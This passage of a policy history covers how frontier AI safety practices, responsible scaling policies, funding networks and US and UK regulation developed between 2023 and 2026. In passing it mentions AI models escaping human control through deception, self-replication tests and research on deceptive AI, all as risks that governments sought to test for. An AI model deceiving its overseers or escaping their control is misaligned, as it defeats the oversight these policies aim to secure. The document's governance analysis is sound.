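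The greatest improvement was probably in the access outside testers would get. In July, companies had promised only to draw on independent experts. The UK government wanted testers to have enough time, and to be able to fine-tune the model securely and study versions without safety restrictions. They would also examine the filters and other software around the model, and see related models of different sizes so they could forecast what a larger one might do. They could discuss their results, except for some secret or dangerous information. ARC had been unable to fine-tune GPT-4 or test its final version. Officials may have learned from that experience, since ARC was one of the organisations that advised them.

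British officials also wanted companies to report to governments much earlier. Before training a frontier model, a company would describe its plans and explain why the training run did not pose an unacceptable risk. It would report how much compute it planned to use, where the computers were, who owned them, and evidence from smaller models. It would update the government during training and again at release. The July commitments did not cover compute or reporting before release. The Centre for the Governance of AI may well have suggested this practice to the British officials, since it advised them and had recommended reports on large training runs in its July letter to the White House.

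In the same section, British officials asked companies to report accidents and near misses to governments, a voluntary version of what Muehlhauser had proposed in April. They admitted that the right authority to receive these reports might not exist yet.

The British list contains little about alignment, though more than the July White House commitments do. Officials preferred the word "controllability" and explained in a footnote that people sometimes call it alignment or steerability. The word appears again in a list of 10 research subjects, alongside privacy and criminality, and misalignment is one of the faults that outsiders might report.

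The British definition is so broad that it covers both a chatbot giving an offensive answer and a model using a harmful ability without being asked. Moderates were mainly worried about the second case, and a company could do a lot of research on offensive answers without making much progress on that.

### Optional practices and preparations to pause

The British list could be more ambitious than the July commitments partly because it committed no one and did not need the companies' signatures. British officials could include thresholds and reports before training even if some companies had no intention of adopting them.

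They called the list a "potential menu" and wrote that they were not suggesting any particular combination of practices and that companies were best placed to decide which ones applied to them. In a note to journalists, the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* also says that the processes were not government policy that anyone had to enact. A company could have adopted the practices on watermarks and bug reports and ignored the rest.

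The wording on pauses is also cautious. Anthropic committed to pausing if its safety measures fell behind, whereas the British practice is only to "make preparations" for a pause. These could include warning customers that they might lose access and planning how to limit the disruption. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested similar planning in May.

The hedge is weaker than it looks, though, because officials also asked companies, in the practice on protections, to commit to taking certain steps only if those protections were in place. A company that made this promise and then missed its own deadline for better security would have to stop, whatever the next practice called stopping. The government said more bluntly in its press release that developers would decide at what level of danger they would slow down or pause.

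The press release also described responsible capability scaling as something several companies were "already putting into action". That description was generous, since Anthropic had published a full policy but OpenAI was still working on one.

Officials were most hesitant about published model weights. They acknowledged the usual dangers but added that open models help researchers, including safety researchers. They wrote that these benefits may sometimes outweigh the risks, but the list includes no rule for deciding when.

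### Who contributed

The acknowledgements list ARC and the Centre for the Governance of AI, along with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the March letter calling for a six-month pause. Officials were evidently willing to take advice from people who wanted to go considerably further than they did.

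RAND, an American research organisation with a long history in defence, also advised them. Anthropic had developed the security measures in its scaling policy with help from RAND researchers who were writing a report on protecting model weights. RAND was therefore another possible link between Anthropic's policy and the British one, although the acknowledgements do not show what it contributed.

Contributors from elsewhere included the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI; the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society; and the four Oxford academics, who worked on ethics in AI. They are plausible sources for the passages on bias, psychological harm and the experience of affected communities, which have few close parallels in the moderates' proposals. The British Computer Society, a professional body, publicly supported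 the list. Adam Leon Smith, who chaired one of its advisory groups, thought the list would be useful for many AI systems already on the market as well as for frontier models.

The footnotes are more precise than the acknowledgements because each is attached to a particular sentence. One cites *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, so officials knew the paper by October 2023, before its November revision. They cited it only to support the claim that some training data can increase a model's dangerous abilities. They cited no source for the thresholds, outside testing or reports to government, which resemble the paper much more closely.

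A later footnote in the same section cites two papers on how to document training data. Their authors include Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who co-wrote Stochastic Parrots and had spent much of the year criticising government attention to AI catastrophe. The footnotes cite three research papers in total, one by the moderates and two at least partly by their critics.

### Soares's criticism and Karnofsky's defence

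Nate Soares, like Yudkowsky, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and thought superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. On the eve of the summit, he went through the nine headings in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* and found most of them fine. He considered security and reports to governments clearly good, tests harmless, and data audits minor. He thought even the labels might help if governments used them to learn to detect who was breaking the rules.

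He objected to the first heading. "There is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now," he wrote, arguing that any work that brought smarter-than-human AI closer carried an unacceptable risk. He accepted that it was good for companies to start naming conditions under which they would pause. But they planned to build stronger models unless certain warning signs appeared, and he thought the default should be not to build them without a very good reason.

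Soares also thought the British government had left out independent risk assessment, by which he meant a panel of actuaries estimating how much danger each company was creating for everyone. The list includes a good deal about outside testers and audits, but a tester finds out what a particular model can do. Governments could use the actuaries' estimates to decide whether a company should be allowed to continue at all. In theory, he added, the company might pay the public an insurance premium for the risk.

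Soares also complained that nobody had a plan for what to do if the tests went badly. If the leading companies announced that they couldn't safely continue, and small research groups were not far behind them, a careful company's pause would gain only a little time. Under the British practices, that company would improve its protections, but nothing in them addresses the groups catching up with it. Soares wanted governments to monitor chips, stop the development of better ones, and aim for an indefinite halt.

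METR had considered what a company should do if its rivals were less careful. It suggested that the company might write an exception into its policy, allowing it to continue development if other developers were creating an unacceptable danger and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. That would at least be honest, but the government would then need the kind of plan that Soares said was missing.

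Karnofsky had published *We're Not Ready* four days earlier, and it addresses many of the same arguments as Soares. He agreed with much of Soares's case. He thought there was a serious chance of transformative AI within a few years, and that if it came that soon, it was unrealistic to expect adequate protection in time. He also thought that training models even slightly larger than the best existing ones added to the danger, since thieves might steal the weights and someone might later find ways to make the models more capable.

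He worried about the pause that campaigners might actually get. A government could ban large training runs but allow companies to keep improving their methods and buying better chips. If the ban ended, progress might be much faster than if nobody had paused. A badly designed law could also depend on trust, in which case cautious people would stop work while reckless people carried on.

He thought a partial pause in the form of an American law against training models beyond the current frontier would probably be good, provided it had broad public support and was meant to last until there was a scientific way to limit the risks. He thought an executive order that the next president would probably cancel was likely to do harm. He had little confidence in either judgment.

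Scaling policies appealed to Karnofsky because people with different views could support them. Some thought the danger was far-fetched, some thought companies would solve the problems as they went along, and others cared most about keeping ahead of foreign rivals. All of them could agree that certain test results would justify a pause. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was to get people to accept that a pause might be necessary, since they could revise the conditions later. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, made a similar case that month in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He called good scaling policies a necessary first step and complained that campaigners for a pause were vague about what they wanted.

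Karnofsky and Soares therefore disagreed less about the danger than about politics. Karnofsky expected lawmakers to treat the companies' promises as a minimum if the public came to want strict regulation, and he thought the promises would still be better than nothing if it did not. Someone who shares Soares's fears might reply that a government with a respectable list of voluntary practices will feel less pressure to pass a law. Karnofsky recognised this risk but thought it was low and worth taking. He disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, which is some reason to treat his optimism about company policies with caution.

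### The complaint about present harms

Another group of critics thought the government was worrying about the wrong things. Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* reports that non-profit organisations and trade unions sent Sunak an open letter on 30 October. The Trades Union Congress, Open Rights Group and Connected by Data coordinated it. The signatories objected to the influence of large technology companies on the summit, which they saw as a missed opportunity.

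The computer scientist Wendy Hall had already told a House of Lords committee that excitement and scaremongering about ChatGPT had led Britain to focus too narrowly on safety. She called the risks "hypothetical" compared with the more immediate effects on society, according to Computer Weekly's *Michelle Donelan reaffirms UK's commitment to AI safety*.

Jack Stilgoe's *Figuring on Biggering* criticised the idea of scaling itself. Stilgoe was glad that companies recognised that size matters, but was wary of letting them frame the issue. People who start from a policy on scaling will tend to ask how large a model can safely become, and may pay less attention to small groups that an existing system already harms. Stilgoe pointed out that such groups are easy to ignore, and that a century passed between the first warnings about asbestos and its ban.

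These complaints apply more to the summit than to the list. In the list, officials had said that companies should study or test for bias, privacy problems, child abuse material and unemployment, and had suggested consulting the communities that a system affects. But their most detailed procedures, with thresholds and possible pauses, were for dangerous new capabilities. The list had no comparable procedure to make a company stop if its current product discriminated against job applicants.

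The critics did get one of the eight discussions on the first day, which covered how AI was affecting society. The summary of that discussion in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) calls the known societal risks "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It recommends applying existing laws on privacy, liability and intellectual property instead of waiting for new ones.

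### What the summit agreed on testing

Donelan chaired the discussion of responsible capability scaling at Bletchley Park on 1 November. The participants concluded that company policies were making progress but had to improve within "months, not years". They also agreed that these policies were only a baseline and that governments still needed to set standards and regulate. METR and Karnofsky had taken this position in the preceding weeks.

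The discussion summary calls the policies "responsible, risk-informed, capability scaling policies". "Risk-informed" probably came from OpenAI, which had named its forthcoming policy a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" because better methods can make a model more capable without making it larger.

Another group, discussing loss of control, went slightly beyond the British list. It thought greater restrictions on some frontier development, or potentially even a pause, might be suitable in the near term. It added that this would work only if governments could stop bad actors from getting around the rules, a worry similar to Karnofsky's about partial pauses. The UK published these summaries as chair of the summit and did not adopt them as policy.

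The summit's formal results mostly concerned research and testing. Twenty-eight governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the risks of frontier AI and promised further cooperation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead an international scientific report on frontier AI. The UK launched an AI Safety Institute to test models and do its own research.

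According to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments and companies agreed on a plan to test models for safety before and after release. Participating countries would develop their own ability to evaluate models, depending on their circumstances. Companies would support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and the companies at the summit promised to let the new British institute test models before release.

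This was an advance on the July commitments, under which each company could choose its own outside experts. A public body with no product to sell would now do some of the testing. Donelan told the House of Commons that nobody should underestimate the achievement, and she described responsible capability scaling as "a kind of smoke alarm for AI developers" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

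The agreement on testing set up a much simpler warning system than the one in the British list. In its update to Parliament, the government did not specify whether the institute could fine-tune models or examine versions without safeguards. It also did not name any test result that would require a company to delay a release.

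## Who carried the ideas into government, 2023 to 2024

In June 2023, the British government's technology department employed just one researcher on frontier AI. The US government was also short of technical staff, and both governments relied heavily on outsiders. Moderate safety ideas could reach officials through AI companies' policy staff, colleagues who had worked in the field before joining the government, think tanks and fellows with outside funding, or experts brought in as advisers.

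Reporters have documented some of these connections in detail, especially those involving Open Philanthropy's money. Their findings about Washington mostly concern Congress and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Much less is known about who influenced the July commitments.

### Company policy staff

Company employees had the most direct access to both documents. The White House asked four companies for drafts of the July commitments, and British officials showed the companies the list of safety processes before publishing it.

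Jade Leung's career shows how one person could take the same ideas from research to a company and then to a government. She led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, including regulation and safety protocols for the company's future systems, and was a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. On 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a research team inside the British government, announced in its second progress report that she had joined. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which grew out of the taskforce, listed her as its chief technology officer.

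The announcement came three days after the British list, so Leung may have arrived too late to work on the list as an official. It is also unclear whether she contributed to OpenAI's draft for the White House.

The large companies had little need for a research institute to introduce them to officials. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022. Most of that spending presumably had little to do with AI safety, but the total was far more than Open Philanthropy spent on its first group of policy fellows.

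### Officials who came from the field

Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. The Washington Examiner obtained documents under freedom of information law about his recruitment of Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university monthly under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows the government to borrow staff from universities and non-profits.

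CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's main funders were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had carefully obeyed the law and the ethics rules, and that his only superiors had been Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner acknowledged that his ties to CSET did not mean its donors had dictated his opinions, since donors often choose people who already agree with them.

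Buchanan is the closest known link between Open Philanthropy's money and the July commitments. He was the White House special adviser on AI when officials and companies were finishing the text, while Matheny had left a year earlier. But Buchanan was a cybersecurity specialist and would have had good reason to want companies to protect their model weights, whatever Open Philanthropy thought. The Examiner's documents are about his appointment and pay, and are little evidence of who suggested any particular commitment.

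### The Horizon fellowships

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy's influence. Politico linked the organisation to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many effective altruists worry about AI catastrophe. The article reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped create in 2022.

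Horizon teaches people with technical knowledge how policy works, in about ten weeks of part-time training. The fellows and possible host organisations then choose each other, and the fellows work full time with their hosts for a year or two. Most had a base salary of $105,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

The three senators working most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little involvement in AI policy. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing law, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. His spokesperson would not tell Politico whether the fellow was working on that plan, but said the senator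 made his own decisions.

Open Philanthropy lists the 15 fellows of 2022 and their hosts, and puts the cost at $2,869,940, which matches Politico's figure of nearly $3 million. Ten of the fellows went to think tanks and other non-profits, three to federal departments or agencies, two to the Senate, and none to the White House. Politico's list of later placements adds the State Department and the House Science Committee, but not the White House.

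By November 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and had at some point made a placement in the White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The White House placement is poor evidence about the July 2023 commitments because its date is not given. A fellow in a senator's office might well have influenced a bill, but the commitments came from negotiations between White House officials and companies.

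The fellows' independence was also disputed. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, told Politico that his organisation had played no active part in screening, training or placing them, even at the beginning. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or select people for their belief in long-term AI risks. Yet Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview.

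That wording probably attracted people who already took the risks seriously, though it does not prove that anyone rejected sceptics. Some fellows still later published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. Others worked on subjects such as auditing AI tools for fairness, which is hard to call a distraction from present harms.

Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted to influence specific policies, and that Open Philanthropy was meant to be only one of several funders. Horizon did have others, but it still depended heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna. Good Ventures, another organisation run by the couple, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. That was more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon had spent in its first year as an independent organisation.

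### RAND and the licensing proposal

Matheny became head of RAND after leaving the White House. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he used it for a policy training programme and a research fund. Luke Muehlhauser, who published his twelve policy ideas that month, had recommended the gift.

Politico also reported a $10 million gift in May for biosecurity research, though Open Philanthropy later listed the amount as $14 million. In October, Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million, again on Muehlhauser's recommendation. Matheny divided this between policy training, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for research on technology and security, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation*. Three later gifts totalled $13.5 million, including $6 million from Open Philanthropy for RAND's Technology and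 Security Policy Center.

On 19 April, two days after Muehlhauser published his list, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for AI licensing to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. The licences were meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. Alstott, who had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House, wrote that he had already shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties.

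Alstott told the recipients that the proposal was not a RAND report and asked them to keep the document and his name off the public internet. A RAND spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email to Politico and said the proposal was not final. He said that Open Philanthropy's gifts did not affect RAND's recommendations and that strict guidelines prevented any funder from influencing them.

Muehlhauser had also proposed licensing, but Alstott may not have taken the idea from him. Alstott had evidently circulated his proposal before sending the email, and Muehlhauser had written that experts were already working out the details of most of his ideas. Alstott may have been one of those experts. The episode is better evidence that people with the same funder were promoting the same policy at about the same time.

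Their effect is harder to judge. The figure of 40 was Alstott's own, and giving a document to congressional staff is much easier than persuading a senator. Still, Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee, and by October Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley had included licensing in a framework for legislation. In September, Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony, including Alstott's, "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

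Think tanks other than RAND were also involved. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had received several Open Philanthropy grants to study dangers from advanced AI, including one in 2020 for the work of Paul Scharre, who later advocated licensing. CNAS said it did not take institutional positions. Open Philanthropy's money also reached newer groups indirectly. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy depended on Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance, as Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reports. But the institute began publishing research only in late September 2023, two months after the July commitments.

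### RAND and the executive order

RAND's involvement in the executive order is much better documented. At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny said RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" he expected from the White House the following week, the Washington Examiner reported. Biden signed the order on 30 October.

In December, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. They had been particularly involved in section 4, which includes the order's reporting rules for AI developers. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated both accounts in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

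Cruz called RAND's role "outsized" and gave Matheny two weeks to explain it in detail and name everyone at RAND who had advised the government on the order. He also claimed that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's September 2023 Senate testimony. If he was right, this is a closer match than anyone has found between Muehlhauser's list and the July commitments. But the testimony came only six weeks before the order, and RAND may already have been helping the White House by then, so the testimony and the order could reflect the same work.

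Cruz had political reasons to emphasise RAND's influence. He was writing less than two months before a presidential election, and he spent much of his letter accusing the Biden administration of using AI policy to censor Americans. He correctly said that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk, the sum of the April and October gifts on Open Philanthropy's website. But he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, though most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

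RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that its researchers had provided expertise on request. This is compatible with Politico's account, since Matheny's staff could have written drafts without him.

Cruz's questions and Bordelon's reporting were about the October order. They can't establish that RAND helped write the July commitments, which the White House had negotiated with companies months earlier.

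### The taskforce in London

The British government openly recruited people who worried about AI catastrophe. Ian Hogarth became chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023 and reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. His team was part of the technology department and was supposed to test advanced models so that companies would not be "marking their own homework", in the words of its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

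Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a doctorate to join the department in April, was its only frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on frontier AI safety. Hogarth had reason to be generous to a colleague, but Rajkumar was at least in the relevant department six months before it published the British list.

The taskforce then grew quickly. Hogarth measured this by the researchers' combined experience in frontier AI, which rose from Rajkumar's 3 years to 50 in September and 150 by the end of October. Some of the new staff came from AI safety organisations, including Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Others had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft. Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director, and David Krueger, a Cambridge alignment researcher, helped plan the research programme.

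Paul Christiano was the most important link to moderate safety writing. He had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models before founding ARC, and was a main designer of responsible scaling policies. In September 2023 he joined the taskforce's advisory board, and ARC's evaluation team became a taskforce partner, so he and his colleagues could explain responsible scaling directly to British officials.

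Christiano was one of seven initial members of the advisory board, most of whom had not built their careers around the risk of AI catastrophe. Three were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The other three were Yoshua Bengio, the doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard, and Matt Clifford, an investor who was helping to prepare the summit.

The Frontier AI Taskforce had 11 partner organisations by 30 October. ARC's evaluators, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, were clearly concerned with loss of control. RAND was also a partner, and the September report names Alstott as a member of its team. But the taskforce also worked with Trail of Bits, a computer security company, and the Collective Intelligence Project, whose founders were developing tests of AI's social effects. It also recruited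 Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on present social harms who had led Twitter's work on AI ethics.

### The critics of the taskforce

Politico wrote in October that researchers linked to effective altruism and focused on long-term risks "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. That is fair for the taskforce's partners on loss of control but seems too strong for the advisory board. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an investigation by the journalistic non-profit The Citizens, cited another Politico story about concerns over ARC and the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Rishi Sunak's AI plans.

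Byline Times examined the members' financial and personal connections. Entrepreneur First, which Clifford co-founded, had taken money from the DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. He was living with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, when Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Christiano worked. Karnofsky had since become an adviser to ARC.

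Open Philanthropy (2017) confirms the size of the OpenAI grant and adds that Karnofsky was to join OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed the shared house at the time, as well as Karnofsky's engagement to Daniela Amodei, who later became Anthropic's president.

Byline Times was also right that Open Philanthropy had given $2.4 million to Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. This included $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators (Open Philanthropy, 2017). But Google had given Mila about $10 million in several grants since 2016, so if donations influenced Bengio, they did not all influence him in the same direction.

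The claim about Krueger is less clear. Byline Times said that he had "personally received" about $2.3 million from organisations connected with effective altruism. One of the grants, $250,000 from Open Philanthropy, funded his research and went to the University of Cambridge through an associated charity. A research grant is not the same as a payment to the academic, though it can still affect what an academic chooses to study.

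The government had said that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. The department did not respond when Byline Times asked what this meant in practice, or whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. (Christiano later joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company.)

### The dispute over capture

Critics in both countries feared that a small network of donors, researchers and companies would steer public policy towards its own concerns or interests. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He compared Horizon to an "ostensibly arm's-length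 foundation" placing foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

The personal connections with Anthropic were close. Moskovitz had invested in its $124 million funding round in 2021, Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Karnofsky was married to its president. In September 2023, Matheny became a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

Levine replied that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that it was "misguided" to think Open Philanthropy or its grantees wanted to make money. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from his investment to philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's position for conflicts and that he was a "financially disinterested trustee".

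These replies are fairly convincing about greed but less convincing about judgment, because a person who believes that Anthropic makes the world safer may scrutinize its proposals less, even without expecting to earn anything. Anyone who moves between a funder, a company and a government can have this bias, even if their motives are entirely good.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that attention to existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might have the patience for only one law on AI. If so, any time it spent on catastrophic risks would be lost to other problems. Hiday, speaking for RAND, replied that analysts could and should discuss both kinds of risk at once, and Levine pointed out that Open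 Philanthropy also funded people who did not share its fears.

Both the July commitments and the British list also cover bias and privacy, though the complaint is partly fair about the British list, whose procedures for dangerous capabilities are much more detailed. But neither document was a law, and Venkatasubramanian was mainly worried about Congress.

Raji also thought licensing would strengthen the leading companies, because few others could meet the requirements. Levine argued almost the opposite, that rules for frontier models would impose costs on companies with vast resources and exempt start-ups building less dangerous systems. Both could be right, depending on the threshold. A licence required only for training runs costing a billion dollars, roughly the scale in Muehlhauser's example, would not affect most start-ups, but it could still protect the leaders from the few rivals rich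 enough to catch up. A much lower threshold would hurt small companies immediately.

The companies disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, but Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, publicly opposed it in June because it "looks like picking winners". Muehlhauser, a member of Anthropic's board, had proposed licences in April. Clark's opposition two months later counts against the theory that Open Philanthropy promoted licensing to benefit Anthropic.

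Licensing should be the clearest test of whether the network captured policy in 2023. Muehlhauser, Alstott, Matheny and Scharre all supported it, and it would have given governments much more power over AI than any voluntary promise. Neither the July commitments nor the British list includes it, so the network did not get everything it wanted.

The absence of licensing from the two texts is weaker evidence against the network's influence than it first appears, because voluntary practices could not have created a licence. The White House and the British government could have announced licensing plans at the same time, and their failure to do so is stronger evidence. It still does not rule out influence over less ambitious ideas. British officials took much of responsible capability scaling from people in this network, while leaving companies to decide whether to adopt it.

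### Which channels mattered most

The evidence points to different people in the two countries. This table ranks the four channels by how well the evidence connects them with each document, from 1 for the strongest to 4 for the weakest:

| Channel | July commitments | British list |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy staff | 1. Moderate: officials asked companies for drafts, and company employees had co-written research on dangerous capabilities | 2. Fairly strong: the list shares unusual terms with Anthropic's policy, and companies saw it before publication |
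| Officials from the field | 2. Suggestive: Buchanan was in post while officials negotiated the text | 4. Weak: Rajkumar worked in the right department, but his part in the list is unknown |
| Fellows and think tanks | 3. Weak: the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote to the White House, but late and about a different document | 3. Moderate for think tanks, since the Centre and RAND advised officials; no evidence for Horizon fellows |
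| Outside experts | 4. Very weak: Biden met AI experts in June, but the fact sheet does not name them | 1. Strong: ARC advised officials, Christiano joined the taskforce, and METR's terms appear in the list |

In the British case, the top two channels are hard to separate because Anthropic had based its scaling policy on ARC's work. Officials could have taken the same idea from Christiano, Anthropic or both. ARC ranks first because it originated the framework and advised the government directly.

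The American ranking is much less certain, because Brad Smith's account covers only Microsoft's draft. If OpenAI's draft from May 2023 already included tests for self-replication, the case that company staff were the source would be strong. If those tests first appeared in the White House's edits, Buchanan and his colleagues would be the more likely source.

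## Licensing, compute tracking and shutdown after 2023

The July commitments and the British list did not include licensing, liability rules, an antitrust exemption or a government power to shut down models. Only the British list included a request for companies to report their compute use. American politicians and officials returned to all five measures over the next three years. Congress had enacted none of them by December 2026. However, for 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a government licence to let foreigners use its two newest models.

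### Licences in Congress

Licensing needs a law because a company that asks a government for permission to release a model cannot make its rivals do the same. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for such a law in September 2023. Under the framework, an independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to test its models before release, manage their risks, control its data and report incidents. The body could also audit developers.

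The two senators' proposal was stricter in one respect than what many moderates wanted. It would have covered GPT-4, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had worried that requiring licences for the systems of 2023 would be too burdensome.

Congress did not turn the framework into law. In September 2025 the same senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would stop developers from releasing the most advanced models unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. By then opponents of licensing had much more influence. One was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI until March 2026. He thought that any federal regulation would hurt American innovation and help China, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

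### The reporting rule in Executive Order 14110

Compute tracking made faster progress. British officials suggested that companies promise to report their own training runs, but voluntary reporting would miss developers that made no such promise. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 therefore used the Defense Production Act to make reporting compulsory. RAND helped draft this part of the order.

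Developers had to tell the government about any training run, current or planned, that would use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They also had to report their red-teaming results and how they protected the model and its weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A separate rule required owners of computing clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second to report each cluster's location and computing power.

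Suppose a company trained a model on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's leading chip at the time. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they averaged 40 per cent of their top speed, they would perform 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second in total. A run of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would use 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the company would not have to report it. If the run continued, it would cross the reporting threshold on the 145th day. The cluster would be exempt in either case, because its top speed was a fifth of the limit for clusters.

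The order's use of 10<sup>26</sup> as a threshold is some evidence that the moderates influenced it, since *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested that number as one possible threshold. This is evidence only if the number was already in the July version of the paper, before the later revisions.

The definition of a dangerous model also suggests the influence of safety writing. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) gives three examples of dangerous abilities: making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, powerful hacking, and escaping human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Deception was on Shevlane and colleagues' list in May, but the July commitments had not mentioned it. A model met the order's definition even if it had safeguards to stop users from reaching these abilities.

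The rule gave the government no power to block a model's release, so a company could report that its model had done alarmingly well on a weapons test and release it the next day.

Trump had campaigned on a promise to repeal the order, which Republicans said hindered innovation. The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished the regulation when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

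### Chips and exports

In its final week, the Biden administration issued a rule that restricted exports of advanced chips to most of the world and, for the first time, exports of the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. Muehlhauser had put export controls on models first on his 2023 list. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

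The same month, a bill introduced in the Senate, the Chip Security Act, revived chip tracking for a different purpose. It would require exported advanced chips to be able to confirm their location, mainly so that officials could catch people smuggling them into China. This capability would also help anyone who later wanted to find undeclared training runs, but people could support the bill without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe.

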